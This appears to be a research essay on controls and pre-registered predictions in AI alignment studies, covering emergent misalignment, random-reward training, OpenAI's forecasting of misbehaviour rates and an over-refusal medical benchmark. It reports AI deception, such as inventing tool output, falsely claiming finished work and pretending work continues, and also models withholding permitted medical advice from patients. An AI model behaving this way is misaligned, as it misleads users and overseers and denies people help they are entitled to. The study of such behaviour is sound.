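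Researchers still disagree about why random rewards work. One explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Another is that clipping, which limits how far each training update can move the model, might favour habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. However, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that clipped updates under random rewards mainly changed how varied the model's outputs were. A third explanation is that strong models can benefit from random rewards whether or not they have seen the test.

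Random rewards can still affect a model, because they reinforce whatever it happened to do. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that if a prompt already draws useful behaviour from a model, some random updates will strengthen that behaviour. The researchers trained a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards, using strings of random tokens in place of questions. Adding an instruction to solve a maths problem changed the results sharply.

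If a team had registered a prediction that its new reward would raise Qwen's score by 20 points, the prediction could have come true even with rewards that carried no information. Subtracting the control's gain from the gain with correct rewards leaves 7.7 points, but this is the full contribution of correct rewards only if the two effects add together. If both kinds of training bring out the same existing ability, correct rewards have less left to improve, and the subtraction understates what they could do alone.

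### A random constraint with a real effect

Some recent alignment studies have used this kind of control. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) proposes that training on narrow bad advice causes emergent misalignment by changing the model's representation of what kind of author is speaking. Nadaf ran identical answers through an open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. The difference in internal activity defined a "persona subspace", a handful of directions in the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space.

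Nadaf then trained the model on bad advice while removing this persona subspace from its activity. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5%, so removing something can't by itself explain the result. However, the random subspace probably carried less of the model's activity than the persona subspace did, and Nadaf did not run a control that matched the amount of activity removed. The experiment also used only one random draw.

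In another experiment the control had an effect of its own. Nadaf prevented the training from changing the model's weights along directions that published misaligned models had changed, and measured

margin = log probability of a misaligned answer − log probability of an aligned answer

A lower margin means that the model leans less towards misaligned answers. The constraint moved the margin by −0.541. A random constraint of equal size moved it by −0.149, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. More than a quarter of the effect therefore came simply from restricting the training, and the remaining −0.392 is a fairer estimate of what the chosen directions contributed.

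The evidence for this effect is modest. The one-sided p-value is 0.033 if each test item counts separately, but 0.052 if items from the same prompt are grouped, as the paper's own standard requires. Both p-values come from testing the raw effect against zero, but the claim about mechanism depends on the difference from the random constraint.

Nadaf also tested inoculation prompting, which uses a prompt to make the bad behaviour in the training data look requested. A scrambled prompt of the same length had about a tenth of the real prompt's effect, so the wording mattered much more than the presence of extra text. Nadaf measured this only at the first step of training and did not check whether the difference lasted to the end.

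Placebo text sometimes has a larger effect. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) gave language models written explanations of energy forecasts and asked them to judge the forecasts. The explanations raised the models' stated confidence but did not improve their accuracy on any of five tasks. A placebo control showed that the increase in confidence came from the presence of text rather than its content.

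In Nadaf's study, the control with the largest effect was harmless training data. A mixture of bad advice from four subjects raised the log probability of misaligned answers by 128.2 units. A harmless mixture, matched for size and variety, raised it by 115.2, so about nine-tenths of the raw effect did not depend on the advice being bad. But when another language model judged the answers, it found 26.9% misaligned after the bad mixture and only 1.0% after the harmless one. Without the control, nobody could have learned from the 128.2-unit increase that the probability measure responds to almost any training.

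A control can even produce more misalignment than the treatment. In the original work on emergent misalignment, the misalignment largely disappeared when researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. Nadaf's runs didn't reproduce this in judged answers. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5–8.0% of the time.

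### One hundred and four controls

With a single control, researchers can't easily tell whether an odd result is typical. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, had many more. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and trained a control for each of the 104 combinations. For 12 of the datasets, the control used the same prompts with well-behaved answers in place of bad ones. They then tested eight kinds of misbehaviour on subjects outside the training data and calculated

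shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that went from 20% to 40% would have a shift of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The division accounts for already common behaviours having less room to increase.

The controls shifted by an average of −0.023, compared with 0.233 for their counterparts. This is good evidence that the bad answers caused the misbehaviour, rather than the prompts or training itself.

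One control, a Ministral model trained on secure code, reached 0.275, which is higher than the average for the harmful datasets. No other control exceeded 0.090. Secure code was also the only control dataset that did not reuse its counterpart's prompts. Domingues and colleagues suggest that training on code in general may have caused part of the insecure-code result for that model. That seems right, but the other seven models trained on secure code showed no such shift, so the mismatched prompts can't be the whole explanation. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, and a second would help show whether the result was due to chance.

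For deception, the controls moved the other way. The harmful datasets produced a raw effect of 0.429, which is how much more deceptive the models became. The controls produced a shift of −0.114, probably because honest answers taught the models to deceive less. The contrast, which measures the effect of training on bad answers rather than good ones, is therefore larger than the raw effect, at 0.543.

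The study also shows why positive controls matter. Two of the datasets directly trained behaviours that the researchers measured, hallucination and sycophancy. Most of the other models shifted substantially on these, but Qwen3.8-27B's shifts were 0.000 and −0.001. A model that did not learn the behaviour in its training data had nothing to generalise, so Qwen3.8-27B's average shift of just 0.001 is little evidence that it resists emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their training technique, which adjusts only parts of a network, may not have reached enough of this model's unusual architecture. The positive controls were rough, since they relied on 23 questions about hallucination and 71 about sycophancy.

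### Choosing between the raw effect and the contrast

The controls in all these studies had some effect. Researchers can rarely build a control that has none, because anything similar enough to the method for a fair comparison will probably share some of its effects. The difference between the method and the control therefore matters more than the method's raw effect when testing a claim about mechanism, though the raw effect may matter more when deciding whether to use the method. If harmless extra training and error-reporting training both halved a model's false claims, the developers' explanation would be wrong, but they would still have a better-behaved model and perhaps an easier way to produce it.

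The contrast relies on the assumption that the control differs from the method only in the ingredient. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability research, proposes that researchers list such assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, they would give a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a statement of what finding would count against it. For Nadaf's random subspace, the list would include the assumption that the amount of activity each subspace carried didn't affect the result.

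### What controls and registered forecasts each add

A control, such as training with random rewards, can show that a forecast came true for the wrong reason. Its value doesn't depend on when someone thought of it, so a sceptic can add one years later if the data and code are available. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) registered its main predictions before the experiments were run, but added several controls during revision and labelled them as later additions. Those controls are still useful, although readers can't know whether the researchers considered others.

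Registration addresses that doubt. Researchers can choose among many reasonable controls and ways of measuring the contrast, and the choice can reverse the result. Nadaf tested whether training on four subjects together did more than combining four separately trained sets of weight changes. Joint training did more by 12.6 units on the registered measure, the log probability of misaligned answers, but less by 9.2 units on the full margin, which also takes account of aligned answers. The registration shows that Nadaf didn't pick the favourable measure after seeing the results, but it can't show that this measure was the better one.

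A target set in advance also revealed a problem that the random control missed. Nadaf had required that removing the persona subspace leave the model's narrow trained behaviour almost intact, but the score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero. The random control had shown that the persona subspace differed from a random one, but the missed target raised the possibility that removing it had taken away the model's ability to play any bad character. Nadaf reports the failure and says the study can't determine whether this happened.

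*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, ICML 2026) proposes a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate, which combines both kinds of evidence. Researchers derive a prediction from the mechanism, register the test, and only then generate the data, using models they haven't examined. Next they alter the supposed mechanism directly, with controls and with interventions of different strengths. Finally, they check whether the claim still holds in new conditions without adjusting any settings.

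Bugaud tried this on a mechanism in Elman networks, a simple kind of recurrent neural network. The registered test achieved an AUC of 0.97 on 300 new networks. Altering the mechanism had the expected effect in all 393 cases, and the claim held in all 160 cases at 12.5 times the original scale. Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses failed to meet their registered thresholds, which may be the most reassuring result because it shows that the procedure can reject ideas.

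Bugaud's procedure is designed for claims about populations of models, such as 300 small networks that researchers can train cheaply. A company can't train 300 copies of its largest model, so a developer with one or two expensive training runs would have to test the mechanism on smaller models and argue that it carries over to the larger one.

A developer can still adopt the central idea by registering a forecast for the control as well as for the method. In the error-reporting example, the team could predict that false claims will fall to 10% with the training and stay between 18% and 22% with the null control, while agreement with false statements stays near 30% in both. If false claims fell to 10% with the training and to 12% with the null control, the forecast for the method would be correct, but the mechanism would explain little of the drop.

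Test recognition would still be difficult to rule out with a matched control, because the control would have to make the model just as good at recognising tests, and just as inclined to behave well during them, without teaching it to report errors. An experiment like the one by Schoen and colleagues would probably be more practical.

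## Registered predictions about AI behaviour and their results

Several research teams have registered predictions about how AI models will behave and then reported the results. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT is the easiest to follow because the researchers published what happened to their forecasts at every stage.

### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues took old ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. To make their forecasts, they had GPT-5.4 write the next reply and counted 20 categories of misbehaviour. GPT-5 Thinking checked the replies. The team simulated only one reply per conversation because adding more had not noticeably improved the estimates in early experiments.

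Eleven of the categories cover harmful content, such as hate, extremism and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's output or telling the user that work is continuing in the background. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 from March 12 to 26, 2026. All the behaviours were rare. The most common was presenting something as true when the model's own reasoning indicated otherwise, which happened 322 times per 100,000 replies.

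The team registered three hypotheses:

- The simulation would forecast these rates better than an assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had.
- It would also beat forecasts based on OpenAI's usual safety tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave and cover nine of the categories.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear at or above a rate of about 0.003%.

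To compare forecasts, the researchers measured how surprising the real counts would be if each forecast were right. If a forecast gives a behaviour a probability *p* per reply, and the behaviour occurs in *K* of *N* replies, then

score = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

A lower score is better, and on average forecasters do best by stating the true rate. One example is calculator hacking, the pretended web searches that first appeared with GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11 scored about 0.0033, better than the simulation's score of about 0.0039.

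The researchers averaged these scores over the categories, which gives common behaviours much more weight than rare ones. The forecasts were too low by a factor of 3.5 for extremism and 2.5 for invented facts, but the extremism error hardly affected the average because extremism was so rare. Anyone concerned mainly with rare, severe failures would want a different score.

### From registration to final analysis

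The researchers registered their forecasts on March 6, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. They left the categories, hypotheses, scoring and tests unchanged, and nobody on the team looked at the real rates until April 21.

After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes in the registered figures. They had incorrectly converted the safety tests into forecasts, which made that rival to the simulation look weaker than it was. They had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting these mistakes made the simulation look worse in both comparisons.

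| Version | Simulation against assuming no change | Simulation against the usual safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| March forecasts, before the release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| April forecasts, after the release but before the team saw the real rates | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Final analysis, corrected after the team saw the results | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The simulation therefore never clearly beat the assumption of no change. In April it was slightly ahead on the average score, but the copying error alone accounts for that lead. It beat the safety tests in the final analysis, but Williams and colleagues corrected that analysis after seeing the outcome, so they say that readers should not treat the result as confirmatory.

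An unregistered paper could have reported the 0.047 as a success and left out the rest. The registration shows that the March forecasts did not convincingly beat either rival, and a company deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only those forecasts. The April improvement was legitimate because the team made it without seeing the real rates, but it came too late to inform that decision.

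The paper also reports results outside the registered hypotheses that are more favourable to the simulation. Over three releases, categories covered by the safety tests changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the safety tests did so in seven. Three of the safety tests' six misses concerned extremism, where their prompts had produced no failures in any model and so implied no change.

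For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least that much. But this comparison favours the simulation, because an assumption of no change does worst in the categories that changed most, and nobody can select those categories before a release.

Calculator hacking was the largest error. The simulation had forecast a fall, but the behaviour became three times as common, and its real rate was 21 times the forecast. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay real conversations between people and GPT-5.4. Because the model was the same, any remaining gap had to come from differences between the simulation and the real service, such as tools that behaved differently. They estimate that a perfect copy of the real service would have reduced their largest error to a factor of about 2.5. This diagnosis is reasonable,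 but it also came after the results, so it still needs to be tested with a forecast of its own.

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

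### The search for new misbehaviour

The researchers predicted that they would find no new kind of misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.4's conversations, and they found none. They assumed their audit would catch any behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.00286% would appear about 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%.

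This calculation is only as reliable as its assumption about the audit. The evidence for that assumption is that the audit found calculator hacking in a simulated release of GPT-5.1, but that behaviour was fairly common and OpenAI already knew about it. An audit that never noticed anything would also have confirmed the prediction. The researchers could test the assumption by planting known kinds of misbehaviour in the records and counting how many the audit finds.

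### Withholding medical advice

Gringras (2026), a physician, suspected that safety training penalises models for saying something harmful but rarely for withholding something a patient needs. Based on this suspected mechanism, Gringras registered a prediction in *IatroBench* that the models with the most safety training would withhold the most from patients.

The benchmark contains 60 medical scenarios, including 22 pairs that present roughly the same case as a question from a patient and as one from a doctor. In one pair, a patient has ten days of alprazolam (Xanax) left, can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks, and asks how to reduce the dose safely. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give a schedule in all five graded responses, though it warned about withdrawal and suggested ways to get a prescription. When the question came from a psychiatrist, it gave a schedule all five times. Gringras scored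 omissions from 0 to 4 and calculated

gap = omission score for the patient − omission score for the doctor

Before the test, Gringras ranked the models by how much safety training they appeared to have had. The correlation between this ranking and the gap was only 0.10 across the five models analysed, but with so few models it would have had to exceed 0.90 to be significant. The test was unlikely to support the mechanism even if the mechanism was correct, so the failed prediction is only weak evidence against it.

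A table in the paper compares each registered analysis with the one Gringras ran. One hypothesis was that every model would leave out important information. All six models meet the criterion in the published analysis, but only five do in the registered one, where GPT-5.2's p-value is 0.08. The registered plan averaged the scores for each scenario and excluded empty responses. The published analysis counted every response separately and gave the maximum harm score to the 18 of GPT-5.2's 125 responses that were empty. Scoring them this way is defensible, since an empty response helps nobody. But nearly all of GPT-5.2's empty responses in the main run had used up the length limit that Gringras set, so they may be due more to the settings than to the model.

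The same table shows a more serious omission. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the main scores, including those for its own answers, and the plan was to compare its scores with physicians' and revise its instructions if they didn't agree well enough. Gringras did not run this check. Two physicians scored 100 responses, but Claude had scored only seven of them. On those seven, Claude's average omission score was 1.43, while the physicians' averages were 0.14 and 0.00. Seven responses are too few to establish how well Claude agrees with physicians, but the choice of scorer clearly affects the results. Claude's own gap was 0.65 when it graded itself and 0.06 when Google's Gemini 3 Flash graded it.

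Gringras also found the kind of pattern that helps to test a mechanism. While writing the scenarios, Gringras marked which pieces of advice were likely to conflict with safety training. The models gave 68.9% of this advice to patients and 82.0% to doctors, but they gave other advice to both at almost the same rate (71.2% and 72.9%). The registered test compared only the two kinds of advice overall and found no significant difference. The pattern comes from an additional analysis of eight pairs of scenarios, and its p-value is 0.07 when each pair counts once. It would make a good registered prediction for a new set of scenarios.

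### A safety instruction that backfired

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports four registered studies totalling 1,584 simulations of AI agents interacting in groups. One study varied how many of the ten agents in a group had instructions to behave in an aligned way. Groups with more of these agents behaved less harmfully in English, by 1.84 standard deviations on a combined index, but more harmfully in Japanese, by 0.77 standard deviations (p = 0.038).

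Fukui calls this reversal "alignment backfire" and compares it to drivers who take more risks once they wear seat belts. A later study found the English benefit in all three model families it tested, but the Japanese reversal depended on the model. This makes it harder to attribute the reversal to language alone.

The abstract describes all four studies as preregistered without saying which of their findings Fukui had predicted. Readers could easily assume that the reversal was a successful prediction. Registering a study doesn't make all its findings confirmatory, so researchers need to label each result as predicted or not.

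### Two failed predictions about small networks

An independent researcher described a much smaller project in a 2026 forum post, in which the proposed mechanism failed its test. The researcher's theory was that a language model keeps information in its internal state only if it needs that information to predict the next token. In a maze, the next step depends on the current position and the goal, but not on where the path began. A network trained on mazes should therefore not keep track of the starting point.

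On May 27, 2026, the researcher published a forecast that a probe's accuracy in reading the starting point would be at most 0.10 higher on the trained network than on an untrained one. The difference was 0.15. The researcher then revised the theory to say that networks also carry forward information from distinctive places in the input, whether or not they need it. Four days later, the researcher published two forecasts for a network trained on web server records. The network retained the size of the first request, as the revised theory predicted, but it also kept a running count of large responses, which the theory predicted would be absent.

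The networks were tiny, and none of the forecasts concerned misbehaviour. But the public record made it hard for the researcher to present the revised theory as the original, and the test on new data showed which part of the revision was still wrong.

### Whose clock recorded the prediction

The forum researcher's dates came from git, a program that stores successive versions of files. Git dates each saved version, or commit, using the clock on the user's computer, and the user can alter that date. A public registry or a website that logs when files arrive gives outsiders a date that the researchers don't control.

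Xu and Chen (2026) used both kinds of record in *What Does a Harness Repair?* They studied harnesses, which are the prompts, settings and answer-reading software around a model. They report freezing the plans for their first three studies on September 30, October 7 and October 26, 2026, but the evidence for those dates is in their own repository. They registered the plan for their fourth study with the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public registry, on November 3. There is no particular reason to doubt the earlier dates, but a skeptical reader would have independent evidence only for the OSF date.

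Other researchers have combined stronger and weaker records. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) registered hashes of its files with OSF at four milestones. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. Between milestones, the researchers recorded amendments in a private repository. *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026) discloses that for some of its plans, the only evidence of when they were written is a file date from a drive the researchers could edit. In one case, the researchers added a threshold and the result to be judged against it to the repository in the same commit, so nobody can show which came first.

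Timestamping a plan also doesn't stop researchers from departing from it. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) calls its timestamp "a record, not a gate". The researchers had written software to block publication of any paper without an earlier registration, but apparently never switched it on. Two other teams enforced their plans with software. In *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026), data collection could not start unless the code matched the frozen version. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a registered replication of an experiment on AI behaviour, used similar checks before each stage and took its dates from the activity log of GitHub, a code-hosting site.

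Hashes and private registrations prove that a prediction existed on a certain date, but not that it was the only one. A researcher could privately register two opposite predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. A registry that eventually makes every entry public would expose this.

Xu and Chen applied their own rules strictly. The plan for their fourth study required them to commit hashes of all the prompts before a certain stage. They saved the hashes but did not commit them in time. After they had read the results, a review by the AI tool Codex found that this was a deviation, and that under their rules any deviation made every result merely descriptive. They accepted this and reran the analysis. None of its 8,426 numbers changed, but five of the 12 claims were no longer labelled as having met their criteria.

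This was probably harsher than necessary, because the missing list could not have changed the models' answers. By contrast, Gringras labels the hypothesis about omissions "supported" while disclosing that one model fails the registered test. Comparing only the labels would give a misleading impression of how well each study followed its plan.

A trustworthy date can't make up for a faulty experiment either. Xu and Chen began with an earlier project in which a change to a harness had improved a model's score, including on new data. They later found that the software had been sending the model the correct answers along with the questions. Repeating the test with the same software could not have revealed this.

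### Measuring skill at prediction

One successful forecast may be luck, so some researchers have tried to measure forecasting skill over many cases. In 2024, Chan proposed that a regulator design new tests based on a developer's earlier results and describe them to the developer without letting it run them. The developer would then predict whether the model would succeed at each task. If the developer's predictions were little better than chance, the regulator might demand more testing or delay the release.

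Chan raised two problems with the idea. A developer that is unsure how its model will behave could run more tests instead of making predictions. And if a regulator penalises developers mainly for underestimating danger, they will learn to overestimate it.

*Alignment Forecasting* has since measured this kind of skill in AI models. Its benchmark contains more than 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset would make a particular failure significantly more common. The researchers trained 17 models on 32 datasets to find the answers. When they simply asked leading AI models for predictions, the AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Models predicting how training would affect their own behaviour did slightly worse than chance.

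The researchers' own system reached 0.80. It uses one AI model to inspect the dataset and a statistical model to combine that model's ratings with how common the failure usually is and how often the target model already shows it. Its Brier score was 0.134, where lower is better. This is a moderate improvement over the score of about 0.17 that a forecaster would get by always answering "22%", since about 22% of the test cases involved a significant increase.

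The system relies mostly on a rating of how strongly the dataset encourages misbehaviour of any kind, so it is more useful for predicting that a dataset will cause misbehaviour than for predicting which failures will increase. The answers also came from multiple-choice questions. When the researchers used the system to remove harmful training examples, the models usually did better on those questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

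*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions about what causes an AI model's behaviour. Its system, CHIVE, finds unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt, and measures whether the behaviour changes. In one case, Google's Gemma model made a coding error, apparently because some parameter names were misleading. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

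The researchers then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some copies could also use one of three interpretability tools to inspect the first model's internal activity. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other.

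This is discouraging for anyone hoping to derive mechanistic predictions from such tools. The behaviours were mostly simple, though, and the tools may be more useful for complex ones such as deliberate deception. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until an experiment has tested them.

### Predicting how often and predicting why

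Like an opinion poll, OpenAI's simulation can forecast behaviour without explaining it. The forecast depends on the sample resembling future use, so it may fail when people start using the model for something new.

A mechanism should allow predictions about situations that nobody has sampled. To explain why some models scored higher when they answered without reasoning first, Xu and Chen registered a prediction that most of the gain would come from questions where the models had previously run out of space before giving a readable answer. This was correct in seven of the 12 combinations of model and test, and in the other five there was no gain to explain. Pilot runs had already shown signs of the pattern, so the prediction was less risky than it looks.

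The table classifies the studies by the proposal's three requirements: a dated commitment, a mechanism and a named effect that should be absent. It includes two from earlier sections, Nadaf's work on emergent misalignment and the March 2026 registration of an analysis for future models.

| Study | Prediction fixed before its authors saw the results | Mechanism | Something predicted not to change or appear |
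|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Yes, but revised after the release | No | New kinds of misbehaviour, but not because of a mechanism |
| Registration for future models | Yes, before the models existed | No | No |
| Gringras | Yes, with disclosed deviations | Yes | No |
| Fukui | Registered, but the abstract doesn't say which findings were predicted | An analogy with risk-taking | None in the abstract |
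| Xu and Chen | Yes, with an outside date only for the fourth study | Yes, for gains in accuracy | Only limits on how far accuracy could fall |
| Forum report on small networks | Yes | Yes | Yes, and both predictions failed |
| Nadaf | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the prediction failed |
| *Alignment Forecasting* | Forecasters did not see the answers, but nobody registered the forecasts | No | Yes, whenever it gives a failure a low probability |
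| Karvonen and colleagues | Forecasters did not see the answers, but nobody registered the forecasts | Yes | Yes, for edits judged unlikely to matter |

Only Nadaf and the forum researcher met all three demands, and neither tested a method that a company uses to train its products. In both cases, the failed prediction was that something would stay the same or be absent.

OpenAI's simulation could be adapted to meet all three. In the error-reporting example, the developers could replay 700,000 conversations with the model before and after the training. They could predict that false claims of completed work would halve, but that claims of physical experiences, such as visiting a city, would stay as common as before. General caution would probably reduce both. At GPT-5.4's real rates, each run would contain about 1,800 false claims of completed work and 240 claims of physical experience if nothing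 changed. With 240 cases in each run, the 90% confidence interval for the change would extend about 15% either way, narrow enough to distinguish no change from a fall by half.

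## Whether advance predictions should be required

The researchers who have registered predictions about AI behaviour did so voluntarily. Whether registration should be required depends partly on how much work it takes, which is easiest to judge from a complete example.

### A registration on one page

Researchers using Vaccaro's template for experiments with AI agents record their models, prompts, pilot tests, exclusions and rules for changing the plan. The registration below applies the template to the hypothetical error-reporting training and adds the details needed for a claim about a mechanism. The null control leaves out the rewarded admissions of failure, and the hedging control rewards cautious wording instead.

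| Entry | What the developers register |
|---|---|
| Models | The exact version of the original model, and ten trained copies: three with the method, three with the null control, three with the hedging control, and one that learns to contradict mistaken users |
| Mechanism | Rewards for disclosing failed steps teach the model to consult its log before reporting, so it makes fewer false claims |
| Manipulation check | In pairs of logs that differ by one failed step, the report will change to match in at least 80% of pairs after the method (50% before) and in under 60% after the null control |
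| Failure that should fall | False claims of finished work, from 20% to between 8% and 12% |
| Failure that should not change | Agreement with users' false statements, now 30%. The 90% confidence interval for the change must lie within 5 points of zero |
| Other behaviour that should not change | True claims of finished work, with the same margin |
| Controls | False claims stay between 18% and 22% with either control. The copy that learns to contradict users agrees with at most 20% of false statements, which shows that the test can detect a change |
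| Size and scoring | 2,000 tasks and 2,000 conversations per copy. A named version of a grading model scores them, and two people rescore 200. A forecast for a group of three copies must hold in at least two |
| Refusals and errors | An empty answer counts as making no claim, and the developers report how many there were. They rerun a task only after a technical fault |
| Results against the mechanism | Agreement falls by more than 5 points, either control brings false claims below 15%, or false claims fall while the manipulation check stays at 50% |
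| Results that leave it untested | Neither false claims nor the manipulation check moves, or the interval for agreement is too wide to decide |
| Pilot history | Fourteen wordings of the agreement test, and two training runs on a smaller model. False claims fell by about half in both runs, and agreement fell by 1 point in one and 4 in the other |
| Amendments | Dated additions that leave the original text visible. If the original model makes false claims in under 10% of the new tasks, the developers switch to a harder set they have already deposited. Any other change after they see results makes that analysis exploratory |
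| Declaration | Nobody has yet tested any of the ten copies |

Vaccaro asks for exact model versions and access dates because a provider can change a model's behavior without changing its name. The prompts would have to appear word for word in an appendix, since small changes in wording can alter the answers.

Readers can use the pilot history to judge how risky each forecast was. The developers had already seen false claims halve twice, so predicting another halving was fairly safe. Predicting no change in agreement was bolder, because it had slipped twice. Vaccaro points out that trying fifteen prompts before settling on one isn't necessarily wrong, but the researcher may have kept the one that gave the expected answer.

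The row for untested results follows *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's initial training. The study marked each registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never turned an unscoreable one into a pass or a failure. Developers whose forecast has failed will be tempted to blame their instruments, but in this registration they can do so only under conditions they listed beforehand.

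Filling in the form might take a day or two. Training is a much larger burden, because this plan needs ten copies of the model, while a team that only wanted to know whether false claims became less common could train one. But the extra copies are controls and repeats, which a careful test of the mechanism would need even without pre-registration.

### Four claims behind a requirement

Anyone who wants to make such registrations compulsory has to defend four claims:

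1. Companies rely on evaluations of alignment methods when they decide whether to release models.
2. Readers of those evaluations have no other way to tell predicted results from selected ones.
3. Researchers are able to make predictions of this kind.
4. A requirement would do more good than harm, and would be a better use of effort than the alternatives.

Each claim is true of some evaluations and false of others, so the argument supports a narrower rule than it first seems to.

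### What companies rely on

Twelve leading AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, all of these frameworks contain safety claims, and companies use many of the claims to justify releases. One type the researchers list is the claim that a company's safeguards are adequate, which would include claims about alignment training.

A critic could reply that a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how the model behaves but not why. This is right for conditions the company has tested. If the model falsely reports its work in 10% of runs, that rate is what matters, regardless of what reduced it from 20%. But users will create untested conditions, and often the company's only reason to expect good behaviour there is a belief about how the training works.

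Most alignment papers do not directly influence any release, though. A doctoral student who tries a new training method on a small open model is not claiming that a product is safe, so the argument from release decisions is no reason to require advance predictions from that student.

### What readers can find out without a registry

The easiest way to learn whether authors predicted a result is to ask them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help people misuse chemistry or biology. Under this standard, companies would state whether they ran the test before or after choosing which scores would count as dangerous. An honest and accurate answer would give readers much of the information a registry does.

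Honest researchers can be wrong about whether they predicted a result. *Reproducibility* describes how hindsight leads researchers to form an explanation after seeing the data and then treat it as a prediction. A team that discussed six possible outcomes in a meeting will easily remember having expected the one that happened.

Readers of company documents also have little to check an answer against. McCaslin and colleagues report that companies sometimes use a substantially modified version of a published benchmark without clearly explaining the changes. OpenAI, for example, turned the multiple-choice questions of one biology benchmark into open-ended ones for its o3 model. It disclosed the change and gave a good reason for it, which was to make the test harder and more realistic. Without such a disclosure, an outsider couldn't know that a company had changed the benchmark, let alone whether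 it did so before seeing the scores.

### Whether researchers can make the predictions

Some researchers already make quite exact predictions. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) studied groups of language models that exchange messages about whether a claim is true. Before the main experiment, the researchers recorded a prediction that a critical value would be 0.435 ± 0.03. They disclose that they worked out some other predictions after the group experiments. In *Natural Ungrokking*, the only prediction for a pilot failed, but all four predictions for a later set of experiments held.

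Only two of the studies described earlier registered both a mechanism and a prediction that something would stay the same or be absent. Neither tested a method for making commercial models behave, and both got that second prediction wrong. This is evidence that such predictions are difficult, but a rule would only require researchers to make predictions, not to get them right, and a wrong prediction can be as informative as a right one.

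A more serious objection is that many useful methods work for reasons nobody knows. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. An automated search for alignment methods can also succeed without anyone understanding why the best method works. Anthropic had AI agents search for methods to counter ten alignment failures. The best method the agents found against deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. It also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and made the model safer in a separate audit with longer conversations.

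A rule that forced developers to name a mechanism in such cases would produce more stories like "internal covariate shift". It would be better to let them write "unknown" in that row. They could still register how well they expect the method to perform in conditions the search did not cover, such as a larger model or a new audit. But they could not then claim that the method will work elsewhere because of how it works.

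Automated search also makes some kind of advance commitment more valuable. If an agent tries 1,000 useless methods and tests each at the 5% level, about 50 will appear to work. Nobody should believe that the best of them works until it passes a new test, chosen before anyone has seen the results.

Early research raises a different problem, because researchers often don't know what they are looking for. Vaccaro replies that registration doesn't forbid exploration. A surprise that researchers label as exploratory and then confirm in a registered follow-up is more credible than one they pretend to have predicted. That is true, but a compulsory form could still discourage people from following up on odd results. *Reproducibility* cites a survey in which researchers recommended pre-registration overall but said that it could add stress and lengthen projects. Exempting exploratory work would avoid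 these problems, and would be safe since nobody should release a model based on such work.

### When models change faster than reviewers work

Peer review of a research plan can take months, and the model being studied may be out of date by then. Registering the plan avoids most of this delay because the experiment can start as soon as the plan has a trustworthy timestamp.

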